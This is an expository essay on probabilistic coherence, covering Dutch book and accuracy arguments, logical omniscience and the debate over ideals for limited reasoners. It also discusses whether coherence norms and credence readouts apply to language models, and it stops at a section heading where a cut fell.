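# Probabilistic coherence as a standard for language models with limited computation

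## What probabilistic coherence demands, and why limited reasoners fall short

Probabilistic coherence is a standard for credences, or degrees of belief. A credence in a proposition is a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means certainty that the proposition is true and 0 means certainty that it is false. Credences are coherent when they follow the rules of probability. For example, a person's credences that it will rain tomorrow and that it will not must add up to 1, so credences of 0.7 and 0.5 are incoherent whether or not it rains.

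Full probabilistic coherence requires much more than probabilities that add up correctly. It includes logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical truth and seeing every logical consequence of what one believes. No person can do that, and neither can a language model, a computer system that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Both are limited reasoners, with finite time and computation. Philosophers disagree about whether a standard that no such reasoner can meet still applies to them. If it does not, a weaker standard has to replace it, and there are several candidates. Because people now ask language models for forecasts and advice, there is also a practical question of how much incoherence is a defect in the model and how much is just a result of limited computation.

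### Credences and possible worlds

For a finite list of propositions, a possible world is a logically consistent way of assigning true or false to each one. There are eight ways to assign true or false to "it will rain", "it will be windy" and "it will rain and be windy", but only four are possible worlds, because the truth values of the first two propositions determine the third.

Credences in the listed propositions are coherent if some single probability distribution over the possible worlds could produce them all. In symbols, let $w_j(A_i)$ be 1 if proposition $A_i$ is true in world $w_j$ and 0 if it is false, and let $c_i$ be the credence in $A_i$. The credences are coherent if there are weights $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m$ on the $m$ worlds, none of them negative and all of them together adding up to 1, such that for every $i$

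$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \pi_j \, w_j(A_i).$$

Each credence is then the total weight of the worlds in which its proposition is true.

Coherence requires that all of a person's credences come from a single probability distribution. Suppose someone has credence 0.7 in rain, 0.6 in wind and 0.2 in both together. Some distribution fits any two of these numbers, but none fits all three. If rain and wind together have probability 0.2, then rain alone has probability 0.5 and wind alone has 0.4. These three probabilities add up to 1.1, so the probability of neither rain nor wind would have to be −0.1.

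### The betting theorem and the accuracy theorem

The older argument for coherent credences is about betting. It treats a credence as a price, so a reasoner with credence 0.6 in A will buy or sell, for 0.60, a ticket that pays 1 if A is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets at the reasoner's own prices that loses them money in every possible world. The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in 1926, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937. The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) builds on de Finetti's theorem in *Revealed Rationality* because it holds in both directions: credences in a finite list of propositions are coherent if and only if no Dutch book against them exists.

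The proof has two halves. First, if the credences come from a probability distribution, every bet at those prices has an expected profit of zero under that distribution. Any bundle of such bets also has an expected profit of zero, so it cannot win in every world. The second half represents the credences as a point with one coordinate per proposition, and each world as a point whose coordinates are 0s and 1s. The coherent points are the weighted averages of the worlds, and they form a solid shape without dents. An incoherent point lies outside this shape, so a flat surface can separate it from the shape, and the coefficients of that surface are the stakes of a Dutch book.

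Now take credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A. They add up to 1.1, so the tickets are overpriced, and a bettor sells the reasoner half a ticket on each. The reasoner pays 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. One of the two propositions is true and the other false, so the bettor pays out 0.50 whatever happens and keeps 0.05. Half a unit on each side makes a total stake of 1, so the sure profit is 0.05 per unit of total stake. (Without a cap on the stake the figure would mean little, since the bettor could double every bet and double the profit.)

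The same method works on a language model's answers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges, measured in units of its recent standard deviation. In one especially incoherent case, the probability was 0.4000 for the range from −1 to 0 and 0.3833 for the range from 0 to 1, which add up to 0.7833, but 0.8167 for the two ranges together. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the whole makes about 0.011 wherever the return lands, because the payouts cancel.

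The accuracy argument does not rely on betting. Each credence's score is its squared distance from the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The sum of these scores is the summed Brier score, and lower is better. According to *Proper scoring rules, dominated forecasts, and coherence*, de Finetti used a squared score of this kind alongside the gambling argument and showed that both lead to the same concept of coherence. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007) prove a general version in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. Any incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that scores better in every possible world, and no alternative to a coherent set scores at least as well in every world.

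In the example, the better credences are 0.55 in A and 0.45 in not-A:

| | A is true | A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bettor's profit against 0.6 and 0.5, per unit of total stake | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Summed Brier score of 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.610 |
| Summed Brier score of 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

Moving from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.45) lowers the squared error by 0.005 whether A is true or false. The two possible worlds are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between them. The nearest point on that line to (0.6, 0.5) is (0.55, 0.45), at a squared distance of 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. The move meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras the squared distance to either end falls by exactly that amount.

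The theorem covers the squared rule and every other continuous scoring rule that is proper, meaning that a reasoner expects the best score only from announcing their real credence. Scoring by plain distance from the truth is not proper. Predd and colleagues give the example of a reasoner with credence 0.6 who considers announcing 0.65. Doing so raises the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.2425 under the squared rule but lowers it from 0.48 to 0.47 under plain distance, so a reasoner scored by distance can expect a better score by exaggerating.

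Coherent credences can still be inaccurate. A reasoner with credence 0.1 in A and 0.9 in not-A is coherent, but if A is true, the summed Brier score is 1.62, about four times as bad as that of the incoherent pair in the table. A forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by precisely 150 percent, an example Andrews and Sarkar mention, is also perfectly coherent.

### Logical omniscience and the Riemann hypothesis

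A logical truth holds in every possible world, so the only coherent credence in it is 1. Both theorems support this. If a reasoner prices a logical truth at 0.5, a bettor can buy a bet on it for 0.50 and is certain to collect 1. A credence of 0.5 also incurs a Brier penalty of 0.25 in every world, while a credence of 1 would incur none. Neither calculation depends on whether anyone has noticed that the proposition is a logical truth. Likewise, if A entails B, the credence in B must be at least as high as the credence in A, however many steps it takes to derive B from A.

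How hard this requirement is to meet depends on what counts as a logical truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists three versions of the relevant axiom. The weakest requires probability 1 only for the truths of propositional logic, which hold because of how words like "and", "or" and "not" work. Stronger versions extend this to all logical truths, or even to all necessary truths. No decision procedure exists for logical truths in general, so even with unlimited time, no program could determine for every sentence whether it is one. Propositional logic does have a decision procedure, which is to check every world, but thirty unrelated propositions already have more than a billion worlds.

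A recent example is the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of the prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. Mathematicians tried and failed to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's language model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, reporting that several independent checkers had accepted it.

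The hypothesis follows from the axioms of mathematics rather than from logic alone, so the logical truth is the conditional that if the axioms hold, the hypothesis holds. But a reasoner who is certain of the axioms must be equally certain of whatever follows from them, and one who gives the axioms 0.9 must give the hypothesis at least 0.9. By this standard, everyone who was certain of the axioms and gave the hypothesis less than 1 before November 2026 was incoherent. That would include a number theorist in 1990 who weighed the evidence carefully and settled on 0.95, while an amateur who felt certain of the hypothesis for no good reason would have had the coherent credence on this point.

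A bettor could even have made a Dutch book against the number theorist by buying the ticket at 0.95 and collecting 1, but no bettor in 1990 could have known that the profit was guaranteed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a sure loss from a loss that somebody could foresee, and the Dutch book theorem concerns only sure losses.

Many people find the verdict on the number theorist hard to accept, and they react the same way to simpler cases. In *Settling the Unsettled*, a critical notice of the philosopher Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts*, Jackson describes a logic student who considers an unfamiliar tautology and forms a credence of 0.5 in it in one version of the case and 1 in the other. Coherence permits only the credence of 1, yet many will judge that the student with 0.5 is the rational one. Skipper and Bjerring add in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that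 logical omniscience is an obstacle to any account of logical learning. That seems right, because a reasoner who is already certain of every theorem has nothing to learn from a proof.

### How researchers read credences from a language model

Testing a language model for coherence requires numerical credences. A readout is a method of obtaining a credence from a model, and three kinds are common. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compares all three.

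The simplest is a stated number: the researcher asks the model how probable something is and takes the figure in the reply. Another readout uses the probabilities from which the model produces its text. A model writes in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The researcher asks whether an answer is true or false and calculates

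$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}.$$

If "True" has probability 0.6 and "False" has 0.2, the credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The remaining method is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of tokens, and count the answers. If 12 of 16 replies give the same answer, the credence in that answer is again 0.75.

Different readouts of a model's confidence often disagree. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) audited several models on a test with ten options per question and found that stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token-probability confidence on the same questions. Researchers disagree about which of the two is the better guide to a model's chance of being right, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the result can change with the method of comparison even when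 the answers stay the same. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence, agreement among samples, and probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and concludes that they are not interchangeable measures of one quantity.

Incoherent numbers may result from the model's beliefs, if it has any, or from the readout. Matta and colleagues make this point about sampling. Counting replies measures how much the model's output varies, and one has to assume that this variation matches the model's uncertainty about the world. A readout can also hide incoherence. When 16 replies are sampled, the shares for the different answers always add up to 1, so sampling passes that test for any model.

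A researcher also has to choose which answers belong together. A session is one continuous context. If someone asks about A in one session and about not-A in another, the model produces each number without access to the other. Within a single session, the model can subtract its first answer from 1 to get the second. Andrews and Sarkar mostly used a fresh session for every question, to mimic different users with no shared context. With one model, GPT-OSS-120B, they also put all 14 of their questions about a stock's next day into a single query, and nearly all of the incoherence disappeared. The remainder was about the size that rounding would produce.

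Answers from unconnected sessions may not be the credences of one reasoner, so it is unclear which of these sets of answers a model should be expected to keep coherent. Andrews proposes fixing a role for each batch of questions, such as weather forecaster, and testing for coherence only within that role, because answers given in different roles may not need to agree.

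## Philosophical arguments over whether full coherence binds limited reasoners

The statistician Leonard Savage (1967), in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability*, described a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digits follow from the axioms of mathematics, so someone who is certain of the axioms and has coherent credences is already certain of every digit. Savage pointed out that this person would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the bet could pay.

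Suppose naming the digit wins $10. A person with no information about it gives each of the ten possibilities a credence of 0.1, so a guess is worth $1 on average. Knowing the digit would be worth $10, so it makes sense to pay up to $9 to have a computer work it out. A coherent reasoner, however, must already give "the digit is 7" a credence of 0 or 1, and so would pay nothing for the computation. Savage asked whether anyone could improve the theory to allow for the effort of thinking, or whether trying would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking, in a reply also from 1967, called the problem entirely general because it affects everything that follows logically from what a person knows.

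### Evaluation, guidance and criticism

Savage's bettor seems to be doing nothing wrong, but "wrong" can mean several things. In *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, Steinberger (2019) distinguishes three functions of a norm. An evaluative norm is a standard for assessing someone's state of mind from the outside. A guiding norm helps a reasoner decide what to think. A critical norm justifies blaming people, or otherwise holding them to account, for what they think. Steinberger writes about logic and outright belief, but the distinction applies equally well to credences.

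The bettor's credences clearly fall short of coherence as an evaluative norm, because a credence of 1 in the correct digit and 0 in the others would be more accurate in every possible world. As a guiding norm, coherence is useless here, because advice to be certain of the correct digit only helps someone who knows which digit it is. As a critical norm, it seems unfair, since the bettor has made no mistake that more care would have avoided.

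Many objections to strict norms of this kind apply to using them to guide reasoning or criticize people, but not to using them to evaluate beliefs. Steinberger discusses several objections to the rule that people should believe whatever follows from their beliefs. One is that the rule is too demanding, because anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem, even one whose shortest proof has more steps than the visible universe has protons. Another is that it clutters the mind with trivialities. Someone in blue socks could infer "I am wearing blue socks or Elvis Presley was an alien", but a person who spent the day making such inferences would be reasoning badly. These are good reasons not to follow the rule or blame people for breaking it, but they don't show that a set of beliefs with gaps is as good, by logical standards, as one without.

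Another objection concerns only how well coherence guides the revision of beliefs. Someone who believes p and "if p then q" may have strong evidence against q, and giving up p may then be wiser than accepting q. Logic rules out holding p, "if p then q" and not-q together, but it doesn't determine which to give up. Similarly, when two credences don't fit together, the rules of probability don't determine which is wrong.

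### Whether "ought" implies "can"

The best-known argument against full coherence relies on the principle that people ought to do something only if they can. If rationality requires logical omniscience, then people ought to be logically omniscient, which means that they can be. They can't, so rationality does not require it. Smithies (2015) sets out this argument in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* in order to reject it.

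It is hard to dispute that limited reasoners can't be fully coherent. Full coherence requires certainty about every logical truth, and there are infinitely many of these, with no limit on their complexity, so some will always be beyond any finite reasoner. Restricting the requirement to propositions that a person understands doesn't help much, because people understand plenty of propositions without being able to tell whether they are true.

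Smithies objects that the argument uses "ought" in two senses. In the thin sense, any standard implies an "ought". For example, chefs ought to make delicious food whether or not they are able to, an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. This "ought" does not imply "can". In the thick sense, people ought to do only what others could fairly hold them responsible for doing. This "ought" does imply "can", but it doesn't follow from a requirement of ideal rationality, so neither sense makes both premises true. Smithies quotes the philosopher David Christensen, who defends coherence and says that "we need not grade on effort" in assessing thinkers.

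Smithies also appeals to patients with Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse. They cannot believe otherwise, yet their belief is a standard example of irrationality. Smithies asks why, if a requirement can apply to a patient who is incapable of meeting it, one couldn't also apply to human beings in general. Carr, in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, is more cautious about what such cases prove, because the meaning of "can" is very flexible. People with the delusion that one of their limbs belongs to someone else still have every concept they need to think "this is my limb", and in that sense they can believe it. The cases count against the principle that people ought to believe only what they can believe at will, but they don't rule out weaker versions of it.

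The argument is therefore strong against blaming limited reasoners merely for being less than fully coherent, which is unfair, and against telling them to become so, which is pointless. But people often evaluate performance on scales whose top nobody can reach. Christensen's example is chess, where even a world champion falls short of perfect play, yet nobody concludes that perfect play is the wrong standard.

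### Whether ignorance of logic is a special failing

The philosopher Richard Foley objected in 1993 that if every departure from logical omniscience is a departure from ideal rationality, then every gap in a person's knowledge of the facts should be one too. Knowing all the facts would also give a person the best possible credences, yet nobody calls people irrational for not knowing next week's weather. Defenders of the ideal need to explain why logical ignorance falls short of ideal rationality if factual ignorance does not.

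In an example from Christensen, Kelly knows that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger and that she is near one, but she doesn't put the two together. Cherry also knows that cubs mean danger but doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, Kelly because she has reasoned badly and Cherry because she lacks information. Christensen argues that someone who made no mistakes of Kelly's kind would be logically omniscient, whereas better reasoning alone would never lead to knowledge of all the facts. Smithies adds that a demon could deceive someone about the whole physical world without damaging their rationality, but would damage it by making contradictions seem true.

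Carr has a separate reason for denying that rationality could require knowing everything. Suppose someone is uncertain of a truth p. It is then also true that they are uncertain of p. To believe every actual truth, they would have to believe both p and that they are uncertain of p, but once they believed p, the second belief would be false.

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, accepts the verdict on Kelly but thinks Christensen generalizes from it too quickly. The generalization is tempting because some systems of logic can reach every theorem by simple steps alone, so people who had to take every simple step would have to believe every theorem. Following the philosopher Gilbert Harman, Dogramaci limits the duty to conclusions in which a person has, or ought to have, an interest. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger. But someone who worked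 on the Riemann hypothesis before its proof in November 2026 had no reason to be interested in any particular line of that proof, which had millions, so the duty to take simple steps did not add up to a duty to believe the hypothesis.

Dogramaci also thinks that the term "ideal rationality" conflates two ideas. A theory can ignore limits on memory and speed simply to be easier to work with, as physicists sometimes ignore friction, or it can describe someone who obeys every norm of rationality. That person would be logically omniscient only if some norm required people to calculate faster or produce more proofs, and Dogramaci thinks such a norm would describe an ideal calculator rather than an ideally rational person. Dogramaci admits to having no deeper argument for this than an appeal to the concept of rationality, so someone who shares Christensen's view of that concept can reasonably disagree.

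Dogramaci argues that the chess comparison fails too, because a chess player has to make a move, while a thinker can form no opinion. That option may be available for most theorems, but Savage's bettor has to put money on some digit, so a defense of the bettor has to explain why 0.1 is a reasonable probability for that digit.

In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, Skipper disputes the evaluative claim. In his example, a logician proves a theorem without error, then hears from a reliable doctor that a drug has probably impaired their reasoning. Skipper argues that ignoring such evidence would be dogmatic, even for a reasoner who never in fact made mistakes. If so, proportioning one's beliefs to the evidence sometimes means being less than certain of a logical truth, and ideal rationality can't require certainty. Smithies would say that the warning may prevent the logician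 from making proper use of their justification but leaves the justification as strong as before. Skipper replies that logicians who stayed certain would have to think of themselves as lucky, without good grounds for thinking so. The dispute depends largely on whether evidence about a reasoner's reliability is also evidence about the theorem. If it is, full coherence is doubtful even as a standard for reasoners without limits.

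### How uncertainty about a theorem can be reasonable

Christensen defends the ideal but also gives one of the best examples of reasonable uncertainty. Someone proves a fairly complex theorem, checks the proof several times and is extremely confident of it. They still shouldn't bet their house against a nickel that the proof is correct. If the house is worth $400,000, the bet is favorable only when the chance of a mistake is below about one in eight million, and nobody checks proofs that reliably.

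Smithies responds that ideal rationality requires taking the bet, while ordinary rationality, which allows for human limitations, requires refusing it. Which standard a person should follow depends on whether the question takes those limitations into account.

Jackson explains that Staffel applies a related distinction to the logic student with the unfamiliar tautology, between a credence being the rational one to have and a person holding a credence in a rational way. Certainty is the rational credence to have in a tautology, but a student who leaps to it on first sight doesn't hold it rationally, while one who settles on 0.5 rationally holds the wrong credence. Jackson doubts this account because it requires everyone's evidence to support every tautology completely, including those a person could never work out even with unlimited time.

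Smithies accepts that consequence. In Smithies' account, the logical facts themselves justify belief in them, and finding a proof only enables a person to use a justification they already had. The number theorist of 1990 would therefore have been fully justified in being certain that the Riemann hypothesis follows from the axioms, 36 years before anyone had a proof. Few readers will find this a natural use of "justified", and the account gives no guidance, since nobody could use the justification before the proof existed.

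Dogramaci prefers to say that the uncertain student is simply rational. Dogramaci proposes dynamic norms, which govern how credences change as a person reasons. They build on Hacking's suggestion that people need to respect only the logical facts they know. Under these norms, a person should become certain of a theorem when they acquire a proof that gives them knowledge of it, but need not be certain before then.

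A truth table roughly illustrates how such uncertainty could change. Peirce's law, "if p follows from 'if p then q', then p", is a tautology that few people recognize at sight. It contains two basic sentences, so its truth table has four rows. Suppose a student starts with a credence of 0.5 that it is a tautology, and assumes that otherwise it would be false in exactly one row, with each row equally likely. As the student checks each row and finds it true, the credence rises to about 0.57, then 0.67, then 0.8, and finally 1. Full coherence requires a credence of 1 from the start. Yet each lower credence is a sensible response to what the student has found so far, and moving to 1 after only two rows would be a guess.

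Smithies and Dogramaci largely agree about guidance and blame. Both can say that the number theorist had no better-supported credence available and did nothing blameworthy. They disagree about whether, in having a credence of 0.95, the theorist still fell short in rationality or only in knowledge. This disagreement affects only the use of coherence as a standard of evaluation.

### Why a step toward the ideal can make things worse

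Zynda (1996), in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, gives up the claim that coherence is an absolute requirement and defends it as an ideal. The paper replies to Foley and Alvin Plantinga, who had argued that appeals to ideal rationality make the theory either irrelevant or implausible. Zynda thinks an unattainable ideal can still matter if some structure connects imperfect thinkers to perfect ones, so that some imperfect thinkers can be better approximations than others. Zynda compares this to a machinist's specification for a cylinder. No lathe makes a perfect cylinder, but the machinist can still use the specification to judge some parts better than others.

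The comparison works because a rounder part usually does its job better. Even if perfect coherence would be best, it does not follow that more coherent credences do their job better. Smithies borrows an example from the philosopher Gary Watson about a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. Ideally, the player would shake the opponent's hand. But the player is so angry that approaching the opponent may lead to hitting them with the racquet, so the best available choice is to leave the court, even though this is very different from the ideal response.

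Smithies gives a similar case about credences. Someone receives a list of 50 theorems and 50 negations of theorems, all so complicated that the person can do no better than chance at telling which is which. The ideal credences are 1 for each theorem and 0 for each negation. A credence of 0.5 in every sentence gives a summed Brier score of 25. If the person instead guesses, assigning 0.9 to the sentences that look like theorems and 0.1 to the rest, the expected score worsens to 41. Someone who guessed every sentence correctly would score 1, but Smithies would not call that person more rational, because a lucky guess is still bad reasoning. Smithies concludes that how well someone approximates the ideal should be measured by how well they reason rather than by how close their credences are to the ideal ones.

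Correcting a real incoherence can also backfire. Suppose T is a theorem that nobody has proved yet, and a reasoner has credence 0.5 in T and 0.7 in not-T. The reasoner notices that the two add up to 1.2 and decides to fix this. There are several ways to do so:

| Correction | Credence in T | Credence in not-T | Summed Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.74 |
| Lower only T | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
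| Lower only not-T | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Lower both equally | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.72 |

A reasoner advised to "become more coherent" could lower their credence in T, in not-T, or in both equally. Lowering only T fixes a violation of the probability rules but makes their credences less accurate in every possible world, because T is true in all of them. Lowering only not-T makes their credences more accurate, but the reasoner has no way of knowing that, and the same correction would have been harmful if not-T had been the theorem. Lowering both equally improves accuracy a little in either case, and Staffel's theory of approximation relies on safe corrections of this kind.

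Ordinary standards sometimes even forbid a move toward the ideal. Carr discusses an imaginary mathematician, Fictional Lagrange, who infers directly from the axioms of arithmetic that every natural number is a sum of four squares. The inference is valid, and an ideally rational reasoner could make it. But most people would call it irrational in a human, because it looks like a lucky guess.

Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that limited reasoners often have to choose between accurate methods and coherent ones. For example, one way to judge which of two cities is larger is to go through a list of clues, such as whether each has an airport, starting with the most reliable, and stop at the first clue that favors one city. This method never produces a cycle in which A is judged larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A. A variant continues until one city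 is two clues ahead. It should be more accurate, because a single misleading clue can no longer decide the answer, but Thorstad constructs a case in which it produces such a cycle.

Thorstad doesn't measure the variant's accuracy, but argues that as the required lead grows, the method becomes a simple count of clues, which in many settings does about as well as a standard statistical model. The examples also concern outright judgments and choices rather than credences. Thorstad accepts that moving a set of credences straight toward the nearest coherent set makes them more accurate, but sees the drawback in how a person's thinking would have to change to get there. This is enough to make "be as coherent as possible" doubtful advice. It also weakens the case for criticizing incoherence, since a person may be incoherent because they chose the best method available.

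### What an unreachable ideal is good for

If getting closer to full coherence is not always better, it is harder to see why anyone should study the ideal. The economist Amartya Sen made a comparable point against ideal theories of justice, arguing that we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world.

Carr answers that norms of rationality could have the same structure as library rules. Borrowers should return books on time, those who don't should pay a fine, and those who don't pay should answer calls from the collections agency. Someone with an overdue book can no longer be an ideal borrower, but the rules still apply to them. Similarly, the ideal for rationality may be to take account of all the evidence one has ever had, and the fallback for people who have forgotten some of it may be to have credences that fit the evidence they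 remember. What a person ought to think then depends on which of their limitations one treats as fixed, and the ideal applies when one treats none of them as fixed.

Carr regards the fallback rules as partly conventional and does not think they can be derived from the ideal. People make allowances for limited memory and computing power but not for overconfidence or wishful thinking, even though all of these are common and can improve with practice. Ordinary standards also do not adjust to what a particular person can do. The boundary between an excuse and a fault could have been somewhere else. Carr argues that only the ideal is free of such choices, so a theory of what rationality fundamentally requires has to be about the ideal.

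That is a good reason to study coherence, but it doesn't supply a rule for limited reasoners. If the fallback rules are partly conventional, probability theory alone can't determine how much incoherence is acceptable for a reasoner with a given amount of time and computing power. Even Staffel, who argues that people benefit from approximating the ideal, offers a way to evaluate thinkers but no guidance on how they should change their credences. Jackson finds this disappointing in a book about non-ideal thinkers, and suggests that philosophers could work out such guidance themselves instead of leaving it to psychologists.

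## Arguments over whether coherence norms apply to language models

The debate over limited reasoners is about people, who have beliefs and make a mistake when they believe something false. It isn't clear that either is true of a language model. A toaster has no coherent credences, but it isn't irrational, because norms of rationality don't apply to it. In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024, revised November 2025), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call such things arational. They ask whether a language model is like a toaster or like a person with contradictory beliefs, to whom the norms do apply. They conclude that it depends on how developers trained the model.

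### Training on text and training for truth

Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous amount of text, repeatedly adjusting it to give a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that this gives the model internal states that represent the world, but they deny that these states are beliefs. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant has made no mistake. After pre-training, a model's internal states are correct if they help to predict text. A simple but false picture of the world would be correct in this sense if it predicted the text better than a true one.

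Hofweber and colleagues apply the same reasoning to coherence. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, so if their beliefs contradict each other, at least one must be false. A pre-trained model learns from the writing of people who contradict one another, and a model that reproduces that writing faithfully may agree with both a claim and its negation. Hofweber and colleagues see no reason to call that a failure.

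The models that most people use have had further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce answers that would earn higher ratings. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the raters reward truthfulness, the model's internal states acquire the new function of contributing to true answers and can then be beliefs. A camera that connects the model to its surroundings might also give the states this function, as might pre-training on text that developers chose because it was true. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because it would not change the states' function. Once a model's states have this function, the accuracy argument for coherence applies to the model as it does to a person.

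One weakness, which Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, is that raters reward what they believe to be true. Another is that the argument relies heavily on the goal of training. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal. Natural selection favored ancestors who left descendants, whether or not their beliefs were true, yet people have beliefs, many of them accurate. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein add that some understanding of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook.

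Hofweber and colleagues can accept that pre-trained models track the truth, because their claim is about what makes an internal state correct. The comparison with evolution is still awkward for them, because if selection for reproduction could produce states that are defective when false, it is unclear why selection for predicting text could not.

### A credence from assent and dissent

To apply the rules of probability to a model, Hofweber and colleagues also need a definition of its credences. Theirs is a broader version of the readout that compares the probabilities of "True" and "False". They start with the probability that the model answers "yes" to "Is it the case that p?". This is too low, since the model could also agree by answering "yeah" or "indeed", so they add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing to get the assent probability, as(p). This is still too low, because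 some of the probability goes to evasions such as "As an AI language model, I cannot address this". They therefore compare assent only with dissent, ds(p), which covers "no", "never" and so on:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

Suppose "yes" has probability 0.50, other ways of agreeing 0.04, all ways of disagreeing 0.06, and evasions 0.40. Using the probability of "yes" alone would give a credence of 0.50, but the formula gives 0.54/0.60 = 0.90. Researchers can approximate the formula using only the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

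The formula allows for incoherent models. It derives the credence in p from one question and the credence in not-p from another, so a model could have 0.90 in p and 0.30 in not-p. Hofweber and colleagues would consider that a fault in the model, not in the formula. They admit that the formula fails for a model that has learned to lie, because it derives the model's beliefs from its answers.

Most current models have been both pre-trained and trained for truthfulness. Hofweber and colleagues think this puts them under conflicting norms, because the first requires them to match inconsistent text and the second requires them to be coherent. If such a model gives incoherent answers, it may have failed to be rational or it may just have learned its data well. To find out which, researchers would have to control the data, for example by pre-training a model only on consistent text and looking for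 any incoherence that remained. They can't do this with today's large models, because the training text is vast and known to be inconsistent.

Hofweber and colleagues mention a companion experiment with partly artificial text, in which the model's probabilities seemed to track how incoherent the text was. They take this largely as evidence that rational norms have some effect on models. But a model that simply copied its data would behave the same way, so the result does little to show which explanation is right.

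Conflict in the training data makes it hard to explain a model's incoherence, but it matters less for judging the answers. Someone who grew up with contradictory textbooks and believed all of them would have an excuse, but their beliefs would still be inconsistent. In Steinberger's terms, the training data may protect a model from criticism without changing the evaluation of its credences.

### Why the likeliest answers may not fit together

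In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that no system that works by predicting the next word can give fully coherent answers, however large it is and even if its data is consistent. The argument depends on how a model gets from its probabilities to an answer. It can output the most probable answer (greedy selection) or pick one at random, with more probable answers coming up more often (sampling).

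Suppose propositions A and B are mutually exclusive, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked about A, 0.4 when asked about B, and 0.8 when asked about "A or B". These probabilities are coherent. With greedy selection, however, the model answers no to A, no to B and yes to "A or B", and these answers can't all be right.

This example also challenges the idea that training for truthfulness leads to coherence. If the evidence supports credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, and raters reward every correct answer, the model gets the most reward on average by always answering no, no and yes. Under the assent formula, its credences would then be 0, 0 and 1, which are incoherent. The accuracy argument relies on a proper scoring rule, and a reward for correct yes-or-no answers is not one. Training could therefore give a model the aim of truth while moving its credences away from coherence.

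Goldstein's main example is about stated probabilities. The model's probabilities for different answers are as if it were unsure which of three hypotheses about A and B was right:

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

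Each hypothesis is coherent. The three hypotheses assign different probabilities to A, and "30%" is the model's most likely answer because hypothesis 1 has the most weight. For the same reason, its most likely answer about B is "40%". But hypotheses 2 and 3 both assign 30% to "A or B", so "30%" has a combined weight of 0.6 and is more likely than "70%". The model therefore gives "A or B" a lower probability than B alone.

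Goldstein turns this into a Dutch book by imagining a casino game with tickets that pay $100. At its own prices, the model buys a ticket on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sells a ticket on "A or B" for $30, which leaves it down $40. If A or B is true, the model collects $100 on one ticket and pays out $100 on the one it sold. If neither is true, no ticket pays. The model loses $40 in every case, or about 0.13 per unit of total stake across the three tickets.

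Sampling does not help. If the model answers the three questions in separate sessions, its answers add up only when the three random choices match, which happens about 17 percent of the time with the weights in the table. The model may also give different prices when someone asks the same question twice.

Asher and Bhar (2024) argued for the same conclusion earlier, in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*. They predicted from the way language models handle negation that the models would be open to Dutch books. They also found that ChatGPT failed to recognize that some sentences were equivalent.

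### Whether a model could state the average

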